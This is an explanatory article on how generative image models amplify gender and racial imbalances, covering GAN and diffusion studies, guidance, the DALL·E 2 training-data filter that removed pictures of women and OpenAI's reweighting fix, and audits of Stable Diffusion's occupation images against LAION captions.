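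Non-white faces almost disappeared from the professors DCGAN generated, while Maluleke and colleagues found no such drop with StyleGAN2-ADA. The most likely reason is the difference between the generators. StyleGAN descends directly from ProGAN, which kept more of the non-white faces than DCGAN did. StyleGAN2-ADA also makes random changes, such as shifts and altered colours, to every picture before it reaches the discriminator. This stops the discriminator from memorising a small set of photographs, which keeps its scores informative for longer. Uninformative scores are one of the main suspected causes of the loss of rare faces.

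The Berkeley group also trained each network for about 2,000 passes through the 12,000 photographs, or 25 million images in total, and used images with twice DCGAN's width and height. The size of the training set is a poor explanation for the difference in results, since the professors' portraits were the larger collection.

Differences in labeling may explain part of the gap. If raters labeled DCGAN's blurry faces "white" by default, the non-white count was too low, whereas the Berkeley study mostly excluded unclear faces. The professor study also used far fewer generated faces, although chance alone would not explain so large a difference.

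Neither group trained the other's generator on its own photographs, which would have separated these causes. Perera and Patel (2023) came closest to repeating either study, in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA on sets of 300 to 10,000 FairFace photographs, half of Black people and half of white people, and the generated faces stayed close to an even split at every size. This supports the Berkeley result for balanced data, but it cannot show what happens to a minority because the sets did not have one.

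### Diffusion models on known mixtures

Perera and Patel mainly studied diffusion models, which did increase the larger group's share in all three of the following comparisons. They trained a small model on 28,760 FairFace photographs, 57.5 per cent of them of white people, and an attribute classifier with 97 per cent accuracy labelled 66 per cent of its generated faces white. The share of men rose from 51.4 per cent in the same photographs to 54 per cent in the generated faces. On FFHQ, the share of women rose from 55.3 to 58 per cent.

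The results from balanced training sets are harder to interpret. Diffusion models trained on equal numbers of Black and white faces generated far more white faces than Black ones, especially with 5,000 and 10,000 training photographs. Amplification of a majority cannot explain this, since neither group was a majority. When trained on equal numbers of men and women from FFHQ, the models generated more women at some training-set sizes and more men at another.

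A simpler cause may be poor image quality. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower is better. On the balanced set of 10,000 faces, StyleGAN2-ADA scored 18 for white faces and 17 for Black faces, while the diffusion model scored 97 and 89. These high scores show that the diffusion model had not learned its training photographs well, so its racial mix is weak evidence about diffusion models in general. Perera and Patel also noticed that models trained on very small sets copied some faces repeatedly, so the racial mix depended on which faces they happened to copy.

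In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models of increasing depth on the same data, a set of celebrity portraits called CelebA in which 41.7 per cent of the people are men. They then generated 10,000 faces. Men made up 40.3 per cent of the faces from the shallowest model, which had two encoding blocks, 37.2 per cent with four blocks and 28.9 per cent with six. The share was 40.9 per cent for a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one, so the decline came from depth rather than the number of parameters.

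They think this happens because deeper networks represent pictures more abstractly and merge neighbouring examples, and a merged group takes on the character of its majority. If a network merged examples in random groups of three, and 30 per cent of all examples came from a minority, that minority would be the majority in only 21.6 per cent of the groups. Hakemi and colleagues varied the training mix directly with handwritten digits, from 60 per cent sixes and 40 per cent nines to 90 per cent sixes and 10 per cent nines, and the deeper models again favoured the more common digit.

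The CelebA result is a large shift in a large sample, but not every diffusion model shows one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on celebrity portraits, a large diffusion model hardly changed the share of faces with clear-cut attributes such as "male". Whether a diffusion model keeps its training mix seems to depend on the network and how well it has learned, much as it does with GANs.

### Does guidance act like truncation?

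Text-to-image diffusion models rarely use truncation, but nearly all use guidance, which also reduces variety to improve quality. Maluleke and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether guidance would exaggerate imbalances in the same way. Later experiments suggest it often does.

Roos and colleagues trained diffusion models on digits with coloured backgrounds and set exactly how often each digit appeared with its usual colour. The generated digits had their usual colour less often than in training when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. They found the same pattern with a set of faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The face set is a less reliable test because the paper gives its imbalance as 95 per cent in one place and 99.5 per cent in another.

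Kim and colleagues used CelebA faces and classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the picture towards a label. As they raised the guidance scale from 0 to 13, the faces drifted towards the majority sex. The share of women varied by 20.6 percentage points for "smiling" and by 39.2 for "blond hair". They then retrained the classifier so that its scores had nearly the same distribution for men and women, and these ranges shrank to 3.5 and 12.4 points. Because only the classifier had changed, most of the drift must have come from the guidance.

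Although guidance resembles truncation, it does not necessarily favour the largest group. Truncation does because it pulls every face towards one average, whereas guidance steers images away from what the model would produce without a prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance increased the real-world majority's lead in 75.0 per cent of cases for mostly male occupations and 70.8 per cent for mostly female ones. These rates are similar, unlike the lopsided result on FLUX.2.

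Guidance can skew a model's output even when its training pictures are balanced. Suppose half the engineers in the training pictures are men, and the model without guidance also draws men half the time when asked for an engineer, but draws women 60 per cent of the time when given no prompt. Asking for an engineer then makes a man slightly more likely than giving no prompt, and guidance amplifies that difference. At guidance scale w, the formula gives odds of a man over a woman of (60/40) raised to the power w − 1. At w = 4, FLUX.2's default, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, so 77 per cent of the engineers would be men.

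## How a filter for sexual and violent images removed women from DALL·E 2's training data

Maluleke and colleagues chose the mix of faces in their training photographs, but OpenAI changed the balance of women and men in its data by accident. In 2022 the company was preparing DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, for a wide audience. It deleted sexual and violent pictures from the training data so that the model would not learn to make them, and this removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. OpenAI described the problem and a partial fix in a post that year.

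### Two models that differed only in their data

The filter was a set of classifiers for violent and sexual images. OpenAI's staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples. To improve the classifiers, they then had people label images that an early version had flagged, most of which were harmless, and images that resembled ones it had wrongly let through.

OpenAI set the filter's final threshold to catch nearly all sexual and violent images, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. It reasoned that a model can always learn something later from extra data, but it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned. The filter removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the deleted images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

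To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, one of its earlier diffusion models, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women.

OpenAI suggests two reasons. Web pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also be biased towards flagging harmless pictures of women. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

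The classifiers used only the images, so OpenAI could use the captions as a separate measure of what the filter had removed. It counted a few chosen words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent.

### Why the caption counts don't explain the chief executives

These cuts are too small to account for the change in the "ceo" pictures. If "woman" and "man" each started with 100 captions, the filter would leave 86 and 94, and the women's share would fall from 50 to 47.8 per cent, which is too small a change to notice on a page of generated pictures.

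The same holds if women start as a minority. Suppose they are 20 per cent of the chief executives in the unfiltered pictures. Removing 14 per cent of the women and 6 per cent of the men would leave women at 18.6 per cent. To bring them down to 5 per cent, the filter would have to remove about four-fifths of the women but only 6 per cent of the men.

OpenAI does not discuss this gap, so what follows is inference. Most likely, the filter worked unevenly, removing few images of women for some subjects and many for others, which an average over all captions would hide. The counts also exclude every picture whose caption doesn't contain the word "woman", and what the model produces for the prompt "a ceo" depends heavily on captions that don't mention the executive's sex.

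Guidance could have widened the gap further. Under the guidance formula given earlier, it adds nothing to the loss if the filter removes women at the same rate from every subject, because the prompt fits women's pictures as well as it did before. But if the filter deletes 30 per cent of the female executives, while the other cuts stay at 14 and 6 per cent, a model that drew 20 per cent women for "a ceo" before filtering would draw about 16 per cent without guidance and 11 per cent at a guidance scale of 3. OpenAI doesn't report the scale it used or how many pictures it based "almost exclusively" on. Some of the difference may also be chance, because only one model was trained on each dataset.

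Later audits of other filters make uneven removal more plausible. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three public "not safe for work" classifiers on photographs they took to be harmless, drawn from Google Conceptual Captions and from MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. The table shows the percentage of these photographs that each classifier wrongly flagged.

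| Classifier | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The CLIP-classifier comes from LAION, the non-profit organisation whose web datasets Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so its errors involve people, mostly women. To find out what triggered it, Leu and colleagues masked random parts of each picture and checked how the score changed. The face usually affected the score most. In one photograph the classifier reacted to a woman's face although the man beside her was showing much more skin.

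Some of the flagged pictures from Conceptual Captions may have been suggestive, since that collection is loosely gathered and shows women posing more often than men. This would explain why the gap is smaller in MSCOCO. Even so, an 18.5 per cent error rate for women supports OpenAI's suspicion about biased classifiers, though nobody outside the company has tested the classifiers it used. If the worst of the three classifiers filtered equal numbers of these pictures of women and men, 45 per cent of the remaining pictures would show women. To remove nearly all pictures of female executives, a filter would need a much higher error rate on that subject in particular.

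Hong and colleagues found that another kind of filter, based on a CLIP score that measures how well a caption fits its image, favored men for some subjects and women for others. Captions with the word "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned a man than when they mentioned a woman, while "queen" and "girl" showed the opposite pattern. If a safety filter's effect also varies by subject, it could remove a small share of women overall but a large share of the women pictured in a male-dominated job.

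### Making the remaining pictures count for more

OpenAI kept the filter and corrected for it by reweighting the remaining images. Its example is a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, and a model trained on them would draw too many cats. Doubling the training error on each dog picture has the same effect as including the picture twice, and restores the even split.

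With real data nobody has a list of which categories the filter thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier, on equal numbers of images from the filtered and the unfiltered datasets, to guess which dataset an image came from. The weight of an image is

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which means that pictures like it are four times as common before filtering as after. Since the filter removed only 5 per cent of the data overall, a weight of 4 means it deleted about three-quarters of such pictures.

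In the example of the cats and dogs, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so the classifier should give a dog a probability of 0.6, which the formula converts to a weight of 1.5. A cat gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, which matches the answer OpenAI reached by hand.

This works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every picture the filter kept is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give all of them the same weight, and nothing would change. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognise broad kinds of picture but couldn't predict whether the filter would delete a particular one, so it used a linear probe, a weighted sum of image features from a small CLIP model.

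OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. On the biased prompts found earlier, its pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. When each caption word was multiplied by its image's weight, the reductions of 14 and 6 per cent in the word counts became a 1 per cent reduction and a 1 per cent increase. The post lists the two words in a different order from before, so it is unclear which rose. If the two words had started out equally common, the women's share would end up within half a percentage point of 50 per cent either way.

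The caption figures are the weaker part of this evidence because they describe the weighted training data, not the images the model generates. Reweighting could restore the frequency of the word "woman" in captions without restoring pictures of female executives. It gives the most weight to surviving pictures that look most like the deleted ones, so if the deleted pictures were mostly sexualised, women on beaches would gain more weight than women in boardrooms. The model's improvement on the earlier prompts is evidence against this, but OpenAI published no figures for that improvement.

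### Choosing what to restore

OpenAI adapted the method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, who had a more ambitious aim. They start with a large dataset whose mix of people is skewed and a small one, called the reference dataset, that has the mix they want. Neither needs labels for sex or race. A classifier learns to tell the two datasets apart, and its probabilities give each image in the large dataset a weight. The method rests on an identity from statistics:

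E_ref[ℓ(x)] = E_bias[ (p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)) · ℓ(x) ]

Here ℓ(x) is the training error on image x, p_ref and p_bias are the frequencies of such an image in the reference and skewed data, and E is an average over the dataset named. A weighted average over the skewed images equals a plain average over images with the desired mix, so a model can learn that mix from the skewed data.

Choi and colleagues tested this with BigGAN and celebrity portraits. Their large dataset was 90 per cent women, and their reference dataset was half women and half men. In a sample of 100 faces generated after reweighting, an attribute classifier labelled 52 as women and 48 as men. Reweighting was less effective overall. With reference datasets ranging from a tenth of the large dataset's size to its full size, it removed about half of the imbalance that remained when every picture counted equally. The skewed data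 were still worth keeping because training on the reference dataset alone produced no recognisable faces.

OpenAI used the same formula but replaced the reference dataset with its unfiltered web data, so the target is the mix of people in the data before any filtering. If the unfiltered pictures of chief executives show mostly men, the perfectly reweighted data will too. OpenAI said it wanted to keep the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and that the bias of the original data was outside the scope of the work. To aim for an equal split, it would have needed a balanced reference dataset, and someone would have had to decide what balanced means for every occupation and country.

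Reweighting also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has deleted completely, because no examples remain to reweight. If only a few remain, the model trains on the same few people repeatedly. Choi and colleagues warn that the numbers of women and men become more even, but the faces in the smaller group vary less, since the model learns them from fewer photographs.

### Looser filters

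For its next model, OpenAI changed the filter itself, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company made its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery less strict and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card repeats both earlier explanations, sexualised web pictures and biased classifiers.

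Stability AI had already had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained on data cleaned with LAION's filter for adult content. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filtering "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, but it gives no figures by sex. If the filter was the CLIP-classifier that Leu and colleagues tested, as seems likely, it probably removed women disproportionately. Stability AI relaxed the filter and trained the model further for version 2.1.

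Loosening the filter has a drawback that may particularly affect women. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one about a person having a picnic in a park, and OpenAI noticed this most in pictures of women. OpenAI's system card does not attribute the problem to the new filter settings, though they plausibly contributed. OpenAI addressed it after training by adding a classifier to detect suggestive pictures. When the classifier detects one, the system runs the prompt again and steers the sampler away from such images. This reduced the rate of suggestive images to 0.7 per cent on prompts chosen to provoke them.

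By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, female and young, and OpenAI addressed this by having ChatGPT rewrite prompts. We can't attribute the tendency to draw women to the looser filter, because the DALL·E 3 system card describes a similar tendency in DALL·E 2. A model can evidently draw many women overall but almost none for a particular job.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets in which between 0 and 9.6 per cent of the images were unsafe. When prompts were written to elicit unsafe pictures, 18.3 per cent of the output was unsafe if the training data contained no flagged images, and 28.2 per cent if it contained 5 per cent. With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1 per cent regardless of the training data. Filtering therefore reduces the risk from people who try to misuse a model, but much of that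 risk remains even when every flagged image is removed.

Friedrich and colleagues also found that some categories of unsafe image contribute more to unsafe output than others. In their original data, pictures of weapons or drugs were 37.5 per cent of the unsafe images but accounted for 0.8 points of a 4.1-point rise in unsafe output. Nudity was 27.9 per cent and accounted for 1.8 points. This favours narrow filters, which OpenAI chose for DALL·E 3, over broad ones. But the most useful filter to keep is the one for nudity, which also carries the greatest risk of removing harmless pictures of women.

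They report that filtering did not measurably reduce quality. They used three measures: FID, a score for how well picture and prompt agree, and ImageReward, the reward model that Abdel Magid and colleagues found to give whiter faces higher scores. None of these measures how many women or men appear in a model's images, so a model could score well on all three even if a filter had removed every female executive from its training data. Developers still use such filters. OpenAI, for example, says it used safety classifiers on the training data for its ChatGPT Images 2.5 models.

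### Filters for quality

Safety filters usually delete only a small part of a dataset. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the images because they closely resembled others, about five times as many as it removed for sexual or violent content. It published no caption counts for the removal of near-duplicates.

CLIP-score filters delete still more. Hong and colleagues used an Amazon program to label faces as male or female in about 11,000 DataComp images that each showed a single face. By these labels, filtering reduced women's share from 41.3 to 37.9 per cent. Matching the faces to portraits of people who had stated their own gender gave a smaller fall, from 44.3 to 41.8 per cent. Both falls are similar in size to the one that OpenAI's caption counts imply, although this filter does not target sexual content.

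Hong and colleagues report that 61 per cent of the pairs whose caption contained "woman" or "women" passed the filter, twice the rate for the dataset as a whole, so the captions alone would have given a different impression. The two findings are compatible because captions that say who is in a picture tend to fit it well, but many pictures of women have captions that don't say who is in them. Together, the findings show that a word count can be a poor measure of who appears in the images, and OpenAI used a word count to measure the effect of its own filter.

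By the matching method, faces grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, then White, Latino and Black faces. This differs from the usual pattern for race. White faces made up 66.8 per cent of the sample before filtering and remained the majority afterwards.

Filters for beauty appear to favour women. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied LAION's aesthetics predictor, a program that predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images it had selected. Of the roughly 1.2 billion images in the study that scored at least 4.5, about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. Captions in this top group mentioned women more often than chance would predict, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. The word "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of these captions,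 "lesbian" in 20 and "non-binary" in none.

The program's beauty scores reflect the tastes of a narrow group. Members of an English-language photography contest site rated about 60 per cent of the images it was trained on. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4 per cent of those ratings. LAION's founder chose the design partly by his own taste. Taylor and colleagues see the result as a version of the "male gaze", the tradition in Western art of painting women to please male viewers. The ratings fit that reading but don't prove it, since contest photographers may submit more good portraits of women.

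The evidence again comes from captions and concerns a threshold that researchers use mainly for later tuning, so we can't infer from it how many women the first Stable Diffusion models learned from. It does suggest that a safety filter and a beauty filter could offset each other's effect on the number of women while changing which women remain. The CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and none of those of people over 64, whereas the CLIP-score filter tended to remove older women. A dataset that has passed through all three kinds of filter could have as many women as before, but with different ages, clothes and surroundings.

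## Sixty-two occupations in Stable Diffusion and in its training captions

OpenAI's word counts did not link a job to the people pictured with it. Outsiders could check Stable Diffusion more closely because its training pictures came from LAION, which was then open to anyone. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) compared the proportions of women and men in the model's pictures of 62 occupations with those in training pictures of the same occupations. The paradox is that a model trained to fit its data should reproduce the proportions in the data, yet researchers keep finding more extreme ones. Seshadri and her colleagues also found this at first, but most of the exaggeration disappeared when they compared the model's pictures with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

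### The first comparison

Seshadri and colleagues used four prompts: "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation, "A portrait photo of" that person, and a photo of the person "smiling" or "at work". They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, for a total of 124,000 images per version. For the training data, they searched LAION's captions for each occupation's name and took 500 matching images at random.

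The researchers used CLIP to label perceived gender. They first used a face detector to remove images that did not show exactly one face. CLIP then scored how well each remaining image matched the captions "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and the researchers kept only images where one caption got a probability of at least 90 per cent. As a check, seven people labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP agreed with the majority on 98 per cent of them.

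The measure of bias amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Each term is a distance from an equal split, so A is positive when the generated pictures are further from equality. In the paper's opening example, 10 per cent of the generated engineers are women, compared with 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures. That gives 40 − 25 = 15 points of amplification. Among training pictures whose captions do not mention gender, however, only 10 per cent of the engineers are women, and A falls to zero.

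These numbers are simpler than the ones in the paper's appendix, where 20.6 per cent of the engineers in the training sample are women. With the "face" prompt, women make up 10.6 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's engineers, an amplification of 10 percentage points, and 2.6 per cent of version 1.4's, an amplification of 18.

Amplification in version 1.4 averaged 12.57 percentage points across occupations and prompts. With the "face" prompt, the appendix figures for all 62 occupations average about 45 per cent women in both the training pictures and the generated ones, so the amplification did not come from a general lean towards men. Instead, the differences between occupations grew. From the training pictures to the generated ones, the share of women fell from 31.2 to 0.6 per cent among technicians and rose from 79.2 to 97 per cent among hairdressers.

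### Female mechanics and mechanics

Seshadri and colleagues trace much of the gap to how people write captions. They searched the captions for words such as "woman" or "male", pronouns, and first names that a program could match to a gender. On average, 59.5 per cent of an occupation's captions contained at least one of these, while the researchers' prompts contained none.

Captions also mentioned gender unevenly, giving it for 68 per cent of the female mechanics but only 30 per cent of the male ones. This fits the habit, described earlier, of mentioning what seems unexpected. Across occupations, captions tended to identify women as women less often when women made up a larger share of the people pictured (a correlation of −0.458).

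Suppose 100 training pictures show 25 women and 75 men, with labels as frequent as they are for mechanics. Removing the labelled pictures leaves 8 women and 52.5 men, so women make up 13 per cent of the rest. The same calculation in odds is

odds(woman | no label) = odds(woman) × P(no label | woman) / P(no label | man)

or (25/75) × (0.32/0.70) ≈ 0.15. The last fraction is below 1 whenever caption writers label women more often than men, and it then pulls the share of women down. In a mostly female job where they label the men more often, it pushes the share of women up. Both shifts look like amplification if the auditor counts every caption.

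For mechanics, the correction removes about half of the amplification. Women were 17.6 per cent of all mechanics in the training sample, so they should be about 9 per cent of those without a label. With the "face" prompt, version 1.4 drew 1.6 per cent women, which is 16 percentage points below the share for all mechanics and about 7 below the estimated share for unlabelled ones.

Across all occupations and prompts, leaving out the labelled captions reduced average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points. The search probably missed some labels. The program that infers gender from names covers European names best, so it will have missed the gender of people with other names more often and left their captions in the unlabelled group.

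### Captions that read like prompts

Besides differing in gender words, captions and prompts can use the same occupation word for different jobs. When Seshadri and colleagues searched the training captions for "president", they found the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a cricket board and a local business association. Given the "face" prompt, Stable Diffusion mostly generated heads of state, often US presidents. The training pictures for "teacher" included a percussion teacher and someone in a yoga pose, while the generated ones showed classrooms. When the word refers to different jobs, there is little reason to expect the same share of women in the training and generated pictures.

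The researchers addressed this with nearest-neighbour matching. They used a program called SBERT to turn every caption and prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each prompt, they then took the 500 captions with the closest lists instead of 500 random ones. They avoided CLIP's text encoder because Stable Diffusion uses it, and its associations could have influenced which captions they picked.

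The average similarity between caption and prompt rose from 0.385 to 0.704, on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The matches for "president" became official portraits of Donald Trump and Ronald Reagan, and those for "teacher" became pictures of teachers in classrooms. The generated and training pictures became only 13 per cent more alike, so matching on text evidently leaves a good deal of difference between them.

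The table shows average amplification in percentage points for each set of training pictures. The four middle columns are for version 1.4.

| Training captions used | "face" | "portrait" | "smiling" | "at work" | Average, 1.4 | Average, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Random, no gender label | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
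| Nearest neighbours | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, no gender label | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

(The last row's four figures for version 1.4 average 4.24, slightly less than the 4.35 in the paper.)

The two corrections together remove about two-thirds of the original amplification. The remainder is small enough to be due to chance for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "at work" or "portrait". The "portrait" prompt keeps half of its original amplification.

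Some of the remainder may come from which training pictures the study used for comparison. Seshadri and colleagues searched LAION in general, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had extra training on LAION-Aesthetics, the subset that scored well for beauty. If the mix of women and men in some jobs is different there, even perfectly matched captions would compare the model with the wrong mix.

### Prompting with the captions themselves

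The researchers also changed the prompts. They generated ten images from each caption in the original random sample and compared these with the training pictures. Average amplification dropped to 0.68 points.

This result was partly guaranteed, so it does not prove that the model copies its data faithfully. Most of the captions contain a gender label, and the model followed such labels 98.41 per cent of the time. A prompt for a "female accountant" almost always produces a woman, so such prompts can show little amplification. The captions without a label are more informative, and their average amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

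Memorised pictures could produce the same result, since the model had seen these captions in training. To test this, Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the captions before using them as prompts. With the reworded prompts, amplification was 0.69 points for all captions and 2.49 for the unlabelled ones, so memory of the exact wording can't be the main reason for the result.

The test can miss one kind of exaggeration. A caption such as "radiology technician performing mammography scan" suggests a woman without specifying gender. If the true chance of a woman is 70 per cent for that caption and 30 per cent for another, a model that always draws a woman for the first and a man for the second exaggerates both leanings. The average share of women across the two captions is still 50 per cent, the same as the true average, so A is zero. Guidance, which Seshadri and colleagues left at its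 default scale of 7.5, tends to cause this kind of exaggeration. It would show with a single short prompt, because no other captions would offset it.

### Occupations that change sides

The formula does not handle occupations that are mostly female in the training data and mostly male in the output, or the reverse. Seshadri and colleagues leave them out because the bias has changed direction instead of growing or shrinking. In version 1.4, the majority gender switched with all four prompts for nine occupations: assistant, athlete, author, dentist, graphic designer, painter, reporter, supervisor and tutor.

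More occupations switch gender majority between the training sample and the generated images when a single prompt is used. According to the appendix figures, 14 of the 62 switch with the "face" prompt, and averaging over the other 48 gives the published figure of 10.24 points. Women are 30.2 per cent of the surgeons in the training sample and 82.5 per cent of the generated ones. For supervisors, the share of women falls from 65.2 to 18.3 per cent.

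Leaving these jobs out lowers the measured average amplification only slightly at this stage, from 10.8 points across all 62 occupations to 10.24. But the model departs furthest from its data in the 14 excluded occupations, where the share of women shifts by an average of 30 points, compared with 12 points in the other 48.

Even among the 48 occupations, the model exaggerates the training skew in 41 and reduces it in seven, such as "journalist" and "manager", so increases and decreases offset each other in the average. An average near zero, like the 1.11 points after both corrections, could therefore hide large errors in both directions. Seshadri and colleagues conclude in a poster that models "match the training data distribution quite well", but their paper uses more cautious wording and leaves part of the amplification unexplained. The paper's wording is easier to defend because the results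 for surgeons and supervisors match the training data poorly, at least before the captions are matched.

Sampling error affects the figures for single occupations more than the averages. About 202 of an occupation's 500 captions have no gender label, which gives its share of women a margin of error of up to seven percentage points either way. A larger count would narrow that margin, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covers a whole dataset, whereas Seshadri and colleagues used a sample.

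### One attorney, four prompts

Small changes in prompt wording affected the results more than most of the corrections did. In version 1.4, women were 42.8 per cent of attorneys with the "face" prompt, 9.4 per cent with "portrait", 43.1 per cent with "smiling" and 65.1 per cent with "at work". An auditor would therefore report that the model depicts attorneys mostly as men or mostly as women depending on whether they chose "portrait" or "at work".

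Across all 62 occupations, prompts with the word "portrait" produced about 29 per cent women on average, compared with 45 per cent for "face". The word reduced the share of women from 43 to 5.2 per cent among salespeople and from 35.5 to 2 per cent among physicians. Less predictably, none of the mechanics in a "portrait photo" were women, but 35.3 per cent of those "at work" were.

Perhaps web captions use "portrait" more often for pictures of men in certain jobs. Nearest-neighbour matching should correct for that, since it favours captions that contain the word. Yet 8.72 points of amplification remain for the "portrait" prompt. Seshadri and colleagues recommend that audits use several prompts and match the training captions to each one separately.

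Settings unrelated to the prompt can also shift the result. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps the sampler takes to remove noise. The share of men varied between 94.9 and 98.7 per cent. The researchers did not try to determine which value matched the training data, because that would have required repeating the caption matching for lawyers.

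### CLIP on both sides of the comparison

CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers for Stable Diffusion, and the full CLIP model labels the finished pictures. If CLIP associates hard hats with men, it could push Stable Diffusion towards male engineers and also label an unclear face under a hard hat as male. The human check makes large labelling errors unlikely, but it is less informative about the faces that the researchers discarded because CLIP's labels were uncertain.

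The encoder's part in the amplification is harder to measure because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Seshadri and colleagues list as a limitation that they could not compare the encoder's associations with that data.

In *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), Kuchlous, Li and Wang tried to isolate the encoder's effect. They prove that the prompt "nurse" must produce mostly women if its embedding, the list of numbers the encoder produces for it, is close enough to that of "woman nurse" and the image network responds smoothly to its input. Because the proof requires the two embeddings to be extremely close, they also trained a small diffusion model on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. For the text, they used older word embeddings in which "nurse" is nearer to "woman" and "philosopher" is nearer to "man".

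Women made up 59.6 per cent of the generated nurses, 44.6 per cent of the philosophers and 50.4 per cent of the people. These differences are in the predicted direction, and the balanced training pictures can't explain them. But only 109 of the nurse pictures and 130 of the philosopher pictures were clear enough to label. If the model generated both sexes equally often, a split as uneven as the nurses' would occur about one time in eighteen, and one as uneven as the philosophers' about one time in four. The experiment makes it plausible that the encoder has an effect, but doesn't establish its size.

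The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 also favors men. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) took captions containing "person" and replaced the word with "man" or "woman". The encoder's representation of the neutral text was closer to the version with "man" (a similarity of 0.931) than to the one with "woman" (0.909). The images generated from neutral captions were also closer to those generated from the "man" captions, including in objects that the prompt did not mention. In version 2.0, which has a different encoder, the gap between the texts was only 0.002, yet the gap at the end of the denoising was nearly as large as in version 1.4. Scores from two encoders are not strictly comparable, but this suggests that the encoder is not the only source of the bias.

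### Matching by image instead of caption

An earlier comparison of Stable Diffusion with LAION had found amplification. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) selected training images by their visual content rather than their captions. They used CLIP to compare LAION's images with the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by one of about 150 occupations, and kept the 1.83 million images that scored above a threshold. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024), adds that they generated 250 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and labelled both sets with a classifier trained on FairFace.

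An occupation counted as amplified if the generated pictures were more than four points further from an equal split than the training pictures. By this rule the model amplified the skew in 56 per cent of occupations, reproduced it in 22 per cent and reduced it in 22 per cent.

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap, although this result seems to contradict Seshadri and colleagues. Applying the four-point rule to the later paper's uncorrected figures, for the same version of the model and the "face" prompt, gives amplification in 42 of 62 occupations, or 68 per cent. The studies differ over what should count as the training population. Searching by image includes pictures captioned "female firefighter" among the firefighters, so it keeps the women whom a prompt that doesn't mention gender is least likely to produce.

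If CLIP associates engineers more with men than with women, pictures of female engineers will score lower against the prompt in the image search, and fewer will pass the threshold. The audit would then overestimate the share of men in the training pictures and understate amplification. The search can also find the wrong subject when the word for an occupation usually means something else in pictures. For "dishwasher", Friedrich and colleagues mostly found kitchen appliances.

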